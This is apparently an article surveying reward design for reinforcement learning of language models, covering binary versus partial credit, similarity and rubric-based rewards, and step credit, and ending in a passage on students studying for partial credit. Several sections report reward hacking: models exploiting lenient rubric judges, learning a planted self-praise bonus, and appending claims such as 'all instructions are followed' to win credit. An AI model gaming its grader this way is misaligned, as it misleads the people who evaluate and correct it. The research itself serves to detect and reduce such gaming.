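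In that experiment, a binary reward added at most 0.7 points to the share of tasks fully solved. Rewarding only the share of new tests passed added 1.7 points for both the 4-billion-parameter and the 35-billion-parameter model. The full *WEAVE* reward added 3.7 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. About one point of that gain came from presenting simpler tasks first, and the benchmark has only 300 tasks, so the advantage of the prerequisite rule is small and uncertain.

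Rewarding the unweighted share of new tests passed worked here, although an unweighted pass rate over all the tests had collapsed for Xu and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast fits the idle-patch calculation. The repository rewards that avoided collapse gave little or no credit for work the agent had not done. Those that clearly beat a binary reward also gave complete solutions the highest score, either through a separate bonus or because only a complete solution could earn every point.

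Most of them also stopped large numbers of similar tests from dominating the score, but doing this by writing better tests is harder than it sounds. One DeepSWE task listed 20 requirements, and Kimi's original attempt missed part of one by defining two functions in the wrong place. That mistake caused 16 of the 137 tests to fail.

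## When can a model not learn without partial credit?

A model learns nothing from a binary reward when every attempt fails. This matters less if the model solves the task once in a hundred tries, because it will eventually succeed. A model that practically never solves the task can train indefinitely without changing.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this case to find out whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. They needed puzzles that no model had seen, so they took Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010, and invented a programming language for it. Robots carrying strips of coloured tape enter a factory, which must accept some robots and reject the rest. The factory has only two kinds of part. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour. A painter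 adds a colour to the end of the tape.

In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. One of its failed factories rejected every robot whose tape didn't begin with blue, so it could find the pattern only at the start of the tape.

### Three training schedules

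The researchers trained the model in three ways on 742 puzzles from this family. At every step, it attempted 48 puzzles 16 times each.

| Reward | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Binary | No progress |
| Pass-rate | Below 0.01%, with the partial score stalling after about 100 steps |
| Pass-rate first, then binary | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |

In the pass-rate run, the model learned to pass more tests but almost never all of them. In the third run, the researchers used the pass rate only as a warm-up and switched to a binary reward while full solutions were still very rare. The model seemed to make almost no progress for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve the whole family. The researchers call this sudden success after a long plateau grokking. At the reported speed, the plateau lasted more than 30 hours on 16 GPUs, so a less patient team might have stopped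 the run.

The model was probably learning during the plateau, though. It wrote 768 programs per step, so even a full-pass rate of 0.01% would produce about one success every 13 steps. At 1%, about seven of the 48 groups would contain a success. The binary reward reinforced each success, and the puzzles are so alike that a method that solves one works on the others. The trained model's factories kept track of how much of the pattern they had matched and went back to the right point after a mismatch. If the pattern never came, the robot looped forever, which the rules count as a rejection.

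### Why the warm-up had to end

Sun and colleagues don't explain why the pass-rate run stalled, but the tests can give partial credit to safe answers. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the pattern is missing. As in the pairs task, the pass-rate reward also keeps reinforcing near misses after the first successes appear. If a group of 16 contains one correct factory, eight that pass 90% of their tests and seven that pass half, the average pass rate is about 73%, so the eight near misses still score above average.

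| Factory | Pass-rate advantage | Binary advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | +1.31 | +3.87 |
| Passes 90% (8) | +0.82 | −0.26 |
| Passes 50% (7) | −1.13 | −0.26 |

Under the pass-rate reward, the eight near misses together receive five times as much positive advantage as the correct factory.

A similar stall may explain why one model in the maths experiment by Clay and colleagues averaged about 0.6 without solving the problem. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers within certain limits satisfy an equation, and the answer is 117. The solutions fall into two sets that share the pair (0, 0), so anyone who counts that pair twice gets 118. The scoring rule gave 118 a fixed score of 0.6, the maximum for a wrong answer, so the model was already getting nearly all the partial credit available.

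They don't report which wrong answers the model gave, so it may have reached 0.6 in other ways. They also guarded against farming. The last of the solution's five parts earned five times as much as the first, because they feared that equal credit would teach the model to stop after a few steps. A solution that went in circles without reaching the answer lost 0.3. These rules worked for the model that began with a 4% success rate, but could not help one that never found the answer.

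### What the warm-up did not unlock

In a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the factory must put certain colours at the front of the tape. Painters can add colours only at the end, so the factory has to take every original colour off the front and paint it back on behind the new ones. With pass-rate training, the partial score on these puzzles rose a little and then levelled off. The full-pass rate stayed at zero, so switching to a binary reward would have left no successful solutions to reinforce.

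The model could also learn the pattern puzzles without partial credit. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on three basic families, then on an intermediate one, and finally on the pattern puzzles. It mastered the pattern puzzles almost completely when the intermediate family involved matching a tape to a more general pattern. It made little progress when the intermediate family involved reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, even though the two intermediate families were about equally hard. Easier tasks can therefore replace partial credit, but only if they teach the right skill. Sun and colleagues point out that such tasks aren't always available, whereas a pass-rate warm-up needs no new tasks.

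The warm-up also helped on the pattern-matching family itself, which the untrained model occasionally solved, so a model can benefit without starting at a success rate of exactly zero. After 100 steps of pass-rate training, a binary reward improved the model faster and more steadily than it improved the untrained model.

### Which skills transferred

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, in which the model writes programs that predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so the researchers used only a binary reward. Their results therefore show what this model can transfer after reinforcement learning, but not whether a pass-rate warm-up helps or harms transfer.

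They trained it on the easiest level of six kinds of problem, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. Its full-pass rate stayed near zero for almost 200 steps, then jumped to about 70%. A binary reward can therefore look as if it is failing shortly before it works.

| Test | Full-pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training level | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
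| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two practised skills combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion | Near zero |

The model did well at combining skills it had learned separately, such as handling a container that both rotates and moves. Before training, it had solved almost none of these combinations. The researchers think skills are easier to combine in programming than in maths because a program can join two pieces of simulation code. The model failed on set-ups in which the object bounces back and forth in a perfectly regular cycle, which require a different approach. Its results on harder versions of familiar problems fell in between, and its success rate dropped sharply as the containers became tighter and the motion faster.

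### When some attempts already succeed

Li and colleagues used a similar two-stage schedule and saw no lasting gain because their model could already solve many of its training tasks. The warm-up only sped up learning that would have happened anyway. Their tasks were also much more varied, and Sun and colleagues argue that in a large mixed collection, a model rarely gets enough attempts at any one hard problem to find a solution and build on it.

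In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard tasks. They trained a model to solve visual puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In a maze, the video shows a path from start to finish. In FlowFree, it shows lines connecting matching coloured dots until the lines fill the grid. The partial-credit reward for FlowFree combined scores for valid paths, dots left in place, connected colours and filled squares.

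With a binary reward, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps, while success on FlowFree rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. With partial credit, mazes reached 72.2% and FlowFree 7.9%. The partial credit for FlowFree was far from ideal. Leaving the dots in place earned 35% of the reward, so a video that changed nothing would presumably earn that much. The model still improved on FlowFree, although it failed more than 90% of the puzzles.

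The researchers say successes on FlowFree were too rare for the binary reward to work, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. If every puzzle had the same 2.4% chance of success, about a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Perhaps the successes came mostly from a few easy puzzles, or 1,000 steps were too few. Progress was slow even on mazes, where most attempts succeeded.

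They also saw reward hacking. When they removed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model being trained sometimes produced implausible images that satisfied parts of the automatic check.

Clay and colleagues repeated their film-line experiment with several models, and the results show how much the starting point matters. The table lists these results next to those for the video puzzles, in order of the success rate before this training. All figures are percentages.

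| Task | Before | Binary | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.5 | 99.9 | over 98 |
| One maths problem | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Mazes | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |

Partial credit made the largest difference when success was rare but not absent, though there is no clear cut-off. Two different models, trained on very different tasks, both started with success rates of about 4%. With a binary reward, one reached almost 100% and the other only 10%, so the starting rate alone is a poor guide to whether a binary reward will be enough.

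In the first row, edit distance gives every answer a score, but the largest model never produced the line and its score stayed flat. Graded scores help only if some attempts get closer to a solution. In Manufactoria some apparently did, even though no attempt fully succeeded at the start there either.

### Documents and robots

Partial credit can also matter for one model and not for another. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in the right order. Partial credit was the share of paragraphs in the right place, while a binary reward required the whole order to be correct. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess almost never earns the binary reward, but it puts one paragraph in the right place on average.

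The researchers then tested the models on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. The two rewards gave similar results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the binary reward did much worse for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect that too few successes made Qwen's training unstable, though they didn't test this. Since RULER contains none of the reordering puzzles, the Qwen result is also evidence that training with partial credit can transfer better than training without it.

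They gave no credit to an answer that repeated or left out a paragraph. Without this rule, a model could have named the same paragraph for every gap to guarantee one correct answer. During training with partial credit, the share of completely correct orders on held-out documents started rising later than the partial score but then kept rising along with it, as one would expect if the model were learning the task and not just collecting points.

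In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robots inside a simulator that generates video of what would happen next. They compared two rewards. A small model gave a binary reward based on whether the task was complete, while a larger model rated progress from 0 to 10 based on four consecutive frames. Robots trained on the progress ratings improved faster at first, but both groups ended at about the same level. Generating attempts took about three times as long with the larger model, so the researchers chose the binary reward.

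Even from the weaker of two starting points, the robots already completed 40.5% of tasks on average. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, they succeeded often enough for training with a binary reward to catch up.

### Credit for the steps of an answer

The robots' progress ratings applied to individual moments within an attempt. A pass-rate reward depends only on the finished result and gives the same credit to everything the model wrote. The maths reward used by Clay and colleagues also gave every part of a solution the same credit, because their judge looked for correct steps but added them into a single score for the whole solution.

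Step credit gives different parts of an answer different amounts of credit, and it doesn't have to reward a wrong result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. It sets up the equations well, which raises the chance to 80%, and then makes a mistake that ruins the solution. The set-up gets +0.3 and the mistake gets −0.8. The total is −0.5, the same as if the model had ruined the solution immediately. The same cancelling makes potential-based shaping safe, so in principle a model can't gain by collecting good steps and never finishing.

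It is hard to know a model's chance of success partway through an answer. One way to estimate it is to stop the answer at several points, have the model finish it several times from each, and count how often it succeeds. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of improving training on maths problems, over 1,668 training runs with six small models. Its main version of step credit used this method, with five stopping points per answer and four continuations from each. These continuations made up 91% of all the text the models produced in training.

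How step credit compared with a binary reward depended on what the researchers held equal. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Held equal | Accuracy with step credit, relative to binary |
|---|---|
| Number of training updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Amount of generated text | −14.3 points |

For the same amount of generated text, the model with a binary reward was updated 584 times and the model with step credit was updated 50 times. The step-credit updates were slightly better, but there were too few of them to make up for the gap. The difference in training time is smaller because computers can generate many continuations at once, and the model doesn't train on them.

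Versions that needed less computation had smaller deficits at equal training time. With one continuation from each point instead of four, the deficit fell to 2.2 points. The researchers also trained a simple predictor to estimate the chance of success without any continuations. The better of its two versions beat the binary reward by 0.7 points for the same amount of text, but trailed it by 0.7 points at equal training time because fitting the predictor took time.

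In a separate experiment, giving step credit a large weight also lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with a binary reward after the same number of updates. The researchers found that the credit still pointed in the right direction, so they suspect that training pushed the model too hard towards it.

These experiments used small models that could already solve a fair share of the problems, so they don't rule out a benefit for larger models or for tasks where success is rare. But this form of step credit doesn't help on the hardest tasks if the model fails every time it tries to finish an answer, because the estimated chance of success is then zero at every point and no step gets credit. A pass-rate reward can still give these failures different scores.

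It also takes much less compute. The tests have to run anyway, although a binary grader can save some time by stopping at the first failure. The overhead that Singh and colleagues measured therefore counts against sampling continuations, not against partial credit in general. Rewards that need a judge model fall in between. Clay and colleagues, for example, used a 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one problem.

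### When partial credit is worth using

The case for partial credit is strongest when nearly every group of attempts fails, but some failures are closer than others to a solution the model can reach. A designer can check the first condition before training by sampling some attempts and counting how many groups contain a success. The second condition is harder to check in advance. If the partial score rises during a short trial and full solutions begin to appear, even if rarely, the partial credit is probably guiding the model toward full solutions. If the score levels off with no full solutions, as in the harder Manufactoria family, longer training with the same reward is unlikely to help.

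It also helps if the tasks share a method, because a few lucky successes can then improve the model on all of them. After that, the designer should switch to a binary reward or make a full solution worth much more than a near miss. In Manufactoria, the switch came while the model still solved fewer than one puzzle in a hundred. Waiting until it solved most of them would not have worked, because the pass-rate reward never got it that far.

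When the model already succeeds sometimes, there are easier ways to get more out of a binary reward. Singh and colleagues predicted how likely the model was to solve each problem and trained mainly on those closest to 50%. For the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but four others showed no significant gain on the same problems. Even these gains mostly reflected faster learning, and for the first model, doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, worked just as well.

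Another option is to give the model successes it didn't produce itself. *MAG* (2026) describes training an agent to operate websites using both its own attempts and an expert's. While the tasks came with expert attempts, nearly every group of attempts at a task had different scores, which gave the agent something to learn from. Once the expert attempts ran out, scores differed only on the few tasks that the agent could sometimes solve. Where experts can supply solutions, a designer may not need to decide how much credit a failed attempt should get.

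## What happens when credit is given for resembling a reference answer or meeting a rubric?

Training can also reward a model for writing a solution similar to an expert's. This doesn't require tests, so millions of published bug fixes can be used as training data, including those for programs that are hard to set up and run.

The risk is that two programs can look alike and behave differently. Suppose a function should report whether someone is old enough to vote at 18, and the developers' fix is this line:

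```
return age >= 18
```

One attempt, `return age > 18`, wrongly turns away people who are exactly 18. Another attempt is correct but looks quite different:

```
if age < 18:
    return False
return True
```

The text-matching function that Wei and colleagues used finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then looks for more shared runs on either side of it. The score is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of characters in the shared runs and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two texts. The wrong attempt and the reference have 31 characters in total and share 15, so the attempt scores $30/31$, or 0.97. The correct attempt and the reference have 57 in total but share only 10, so it scores $20/57$, or 0.35. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would reinforce the wrong one and penalise the correct one.

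### Better than almost no signal

Despite this weakness, the training improved the model's programming. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on developers' bug fixes for 1,600 steps, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Given the files that needed changing, the model fixed 34.8% of the issues, up from 5.4% before training.

Much of that increase came from learning to format a change correctly, which the untrained model did in only 12.2% of its answers. A copy of the model trained to imitate worked examples is a fairer comparison, because it got the format right about as often as the similarity-trained model (96.2% against 95.6%). That copy fixed only 29.6% of the issues.

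The copy rewarded only for exact matches learned the format equally well but fixed fewer bugs. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because a patch can be written in so many ways that a model rarely matches the developers' version exactly. The similarity reward therefore beat a reward that taught the model little beyond the format. A binary reward from tests would have been much harder to beat, since it would also have accepted correct fixes that the developers didn't write.

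The similarity-trained model also improved on some tasks outside its training. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. Most of this gain again came from formatting, and under a more lenient reading of the answers the score rose from 70.9% to 73.7%. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but the imitation-trained copy reached 75.1%, so that gain may come more from the training data than from the reward. Its scores on difficult tasks using software libraries didn't change.

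This is some evidence against proxy chasing, because a model that had only learned to mimic the look of developers' patches should not get better at maths. But the researchers don't report these scores for the exact-match copy, so we can't tell how much of the transfer came from partial credit.

### Comparing meaning instead of wording

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, used a 72-billion-parameter model to judge whether each patch was similar in meaning to the developers' patch. The reward was the probability the judge gave to "yes". A patch that changed nothing scored 0, and one that the software couldn't read scored −1.

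They trained some copies of a 14-billion-parameter model with this reward and others with a text-similarity reward. They also tried setting scores below 0.5 to zero for each reward. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed, averaged over four attempts, when the model received the right files and when it received four files picked by a search step.

| Reward | Right files | Files from search |
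|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Wording | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Wording, low scores set to zero | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Meaning | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Meaning, low scores set to zero | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Every reward improved results on real tests. Rewarding similar meaning did better than rewarding similar wording, but by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, or about two and five issues out of 500. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

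Removing low scores helped slightly when scoring wording but not when scoring meaning. The researchers conclude that wording scores below 0.5 are unreliable. In the voting example, however, this cut-off would remove the correct attempt's score of 0.35 and keep the wrong attempt's 0.97. The cut-off removes noisy low scores, but the most harmful errors may be wrong attempts that score high.

For contest problems, which take little compute to test, the same team used a binary reward. When they added a penalty of −1 for switching between languages while reasoning, the model got worse at programming. They think that when every program in a group was wrong, the penalty made wrong answers with reasoning in a single language score higher than the others.

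### How a rubric becomes a score

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no tests and can be answered well in many ways. Rubrics are the usual substitute for tests. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, explicitly presents them as a way of giving partial credit.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. Each rubric has 7.5 criteria on average. The rubric-writing model labels each criterion as essential, important or optional, or as a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the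 reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. One answer might work through the formula and recommend all 780 units, while another might recommend 150 without explaining why.

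| Criterion | Weight | 780 units, with working | 150 units, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Doesn't give the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | no | yes |
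| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.36** |

The answer that recommends five times the safe dose gets the higher reward. Like the brute-force program, it earns many small points but gets the main thing wrong.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, raise the related objection that very different combinations of met criteria can add up to the same reward. They replace the fixed points with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones.

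Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, perhaps because a judge can decide that a dangerous dose outweighs good reasoning.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a copy trained on marks given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the relative gain was up to 7%. This smaller gain is better evidence that the model learned more than how to get high marks from GPT-4o-mini.

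### What a stronger judge makes of the gains

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked such gains with judges not used in training. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and another on science questions, first with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and then, in separate runs, with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The outside judges, a panel of three leading models, marked the results against the same rubrics.

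Under GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how much of the model's newly earned rubric credit all three panel members rejected.

| Field and training judge | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
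| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs that used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model was newly getting credit mostly for things the panel considered wrong. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

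The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, the bicarbonate rubric's item on showing the calculation also asks for the safer, adjusted dose. A strict judge would not credit the 780-unit answer for that item, which would lower its reward from 0.51 to 0.38. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Human graders also sometimes reward work that only looks right. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited the same kinds of mistakes more often instead of finding new kinds.

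A disagreement between judges doesn't by itself prove that the training judge's flaws caused the damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested for a causal link by planting a flaw in the judge, a bonus of 0.5 added to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to produce the feature while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

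A 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it was trained without a planted flaw in the reward, but fell to 36.1 when the reward included a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was large, so real flaws may do less harm. The model also tended to exploit a flaw sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In that case, ordinary training makes the feature more common even before the model starts exploiting the flaw.

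### A careful judge with an incomplete rubric

Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare answers from the medical model trained this way with answers from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't.

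On a seven-point scale, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness after training, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This is likely because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while only about 9% depended on getting facts right or leaving something out. Over training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

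A partial score that rises while overall quality falls is one sign of proxy chasing. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers trained each version only once and their measure of quality also relies on ratings by language models. They also didn't train a version that earned credit only for meeting every criterion. Such a version might have had the same problem, because a long answer with several false claims can still meet every criterion in a rubric that seldom mentions errors. The rubric's omissions therefore explain this result better than partial credit does.

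### Partial and full credit under the same rubric

To isolate the effect of partial credit, researchers have to keep the rubric and the judge fixed and change only how the judge's verdicts determine the reward. *AdvancedIF* (2025) did this on tasks with detailed instructions, such as recommending five to eight hikes, sorted by duration, with the trail names in a particular style. It trained copies of Llama 4 Maverick with three different rewards and counted the answers that met every criterion.

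| Reward | Answers meeting every criterion |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.4% |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6% |
| Half for the share, half for meeting all | 55.7% |
| Only for meeting all | 58.1% |

Partial credit produced about a third of the gain that all-or-nothing credit did. A different model judged the test answers, so the gains don't come only from fitting the training judge's preferences. The researchers suggest that all-or-nothing credit makes the model attend to every criterion, and that the share of criteria met may be a noisier signal. They call the comparison preliminary. The setup also favored all-or-nothing credit, because the model already met every criterion on the benchmark about half the time before training. If it did nearly as well on the training prompts, most groups of sampled answers would have contained a success to reward.

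All-or-nothing credit didn't stop the model from gaming the judge. In early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge sometimes accepted them as true. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean answer without self-evaluation and one requiring a complete final sentence. Failing these criteria carries a much larger penalty under all-or-nothing credit. If a rubric has seven other criteria, an answer that fails only the self-evaluation criterion loses a ninth of its reward under partial credit and all of it under all-or-nothing credit.

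*Autorubric* (2026) shows that partial credit can still lead to complete answers. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of the same collection, rewarding the model for each criterion it met. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter. The same prompts were used to choose which version of the model to keep, so the result probably overstates the improvement slightly. *Autorubric* also did not compare the model with a copy rewarded only for meeting every criterion.

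### Rewarding true statements

When the goal is factual accuracy, a long answer can similarly earn credit for its share of true claims or only for having no false ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches by checking answers against web pages. The graded reward, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and gives credit for the share that the pages support. The binary reward is 1 if a judge finds nothing in the answer that contradicts the pages, and 0 otherwise.

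The table shows the percentage of false claims in long answers, the percentage of short questions answered wrongly, and the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates answers to everyday requests.

| Model and reward | False claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, graded | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
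| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, graded | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

Both rewards reduced errors, and judges not used in training confirmed this. But the graded reward also made the answers worse overall, especially for the larger model. It wrote vague, obviously true statements and added accurate but irrelevant facts, which raised the share of true claims without helping the reader. The model trained with the binary reward made fewer than half as many claims in its biographies (13.6 instead of 30.0), but nearly the same number of correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8).

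The two rewards differ in more than the amount of credit they give, because the binary reward also depends on contradictions instead of support and applies to the answer as a whole. Two further versions help separate these differences. When the same kind of judge rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles. When the researchers made VeriScore binary by giving 1 to any score above 0.5, quality still fell. So an all-or-nothing reward was not enough by itself to maintain quality, at least with such a lenient threshold.

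Under the binary reward, "I don't know" is also an obvious safe answer. It contradicts nothing and earns the full reward of 1, so $c = 1$ in the safe-answer formula and no real attempt can do better on average. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the trained model answering. When that penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable penalty, the model used "I don't know" selectively. On GPQA, it declined 27.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training (48.8% against 48.2%), so the gain came from choosing better when to answer rather than from learning more science.

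### Essentials first, and other remedies

A designer can keep partial credit but require certain criteria before any others count. In the bicarbonate example, requiring the safe dose would give the 780-unit answer 0 and leave the 150-unit answer with 0.36, which ranks them correctly. Requiring both essential criteria would give both answers 0, because the 150-unit answer doesn't show the formula. Each added requirement brings the reward closer to all-or-nothing credit, which provides no signal when every attempt fails.

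The result from *AdvancedIF* is encouraging for strict requirements in general, but every criterion was treated as essential, so it doesn't test a reward with only one or two essential criteria. An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that the lesser criteria are worth keeping. Models trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9% on a set of HealthBench questions, compared with 37.2% for models trained on the full rubric. Models trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, so adjusting the weights may matter less than expected.

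Requirements also depend on the judge, because an answer wrongly judged to meet the essential criterion can still earn all the other points. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. Nor can requirements help much in ranking answers that already meet them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to rewards that fail to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. When some questions have checkable answers, a designer can combine rubric rewards with rewards for verified answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a case in which such a mixture beat either kind alone.

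Another remedy is to make the rubric harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary to look well organised, then no longer earns credit every time. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and a stronger model to mark the answers to new questions.

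For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria removed at random, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. The benefit was smaller in the medical runs, where removing criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. Random removal slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have kept the score much higher than removing criteria did.

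The training judge's score doesn't show the peak, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop training. A stronger judge can show the peak, but the one Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

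## Do students study for partial credit instead of understanding?

Engineering exams often give points for a sensible approach even when the answer is wrong. Suppose students learn from a homework problem that a 100-newton load in the middle of a plank puts 50 newtons on each of its two supports. On the exam, the supports are 4 metres apart and the load is 1 metre from the left one, so the left support carries 75 newtons and the right one 25. A student who remembers only the homework solution can draw the plank, label the forces, write that the supports together carry 100 newtons, and conclude that each carries 50. The diagram and the equation are right, so a generous grader might award 60%.

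Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald (2019) argue in *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses* that most of their students at Michigan State University studied for partial credit instead of understanding. The students memorised problems from homework, lectures and old exams, then matched each exam question to the memorised problem it most resembled. They wrote out the solution they remembered, adjusting it to look relevant.

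Memorising a solution can seem safer to students than learning the method, which takes weeks and may still end in a wrong answer. Partial credit can similarly teach a language model to give safe answers. But unlike a model in training, students know the grading rule in advance and can plan around it.

The direct evidence that students study for partial credit instead of understanding is thin. It comes from informal classroom experiments and hundreds of informal conversations, and the researchers published no count of how many students studied this way. They did test whether students learn more when copying a remembered solution stops earning points, as this account predicts.

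### The Michigan State experiment

The course was mechanics of materials, a second-year subject about how solid objects stretch, bend and twist under load. In the control sections, Instructor X graded homework, set two midterm exams and gave partial credit for a correct approach. Instructors Y and Z used mastery grading, with only three possible scores for each exam problem.

| Score | What earns it |
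|---|---|
| 100% | A correct answer with a complete, clear solution |
| 80% | A wrong answer caused by one or two minor errors in an otherwise correct solution |
| 0% | Any conceptual error |

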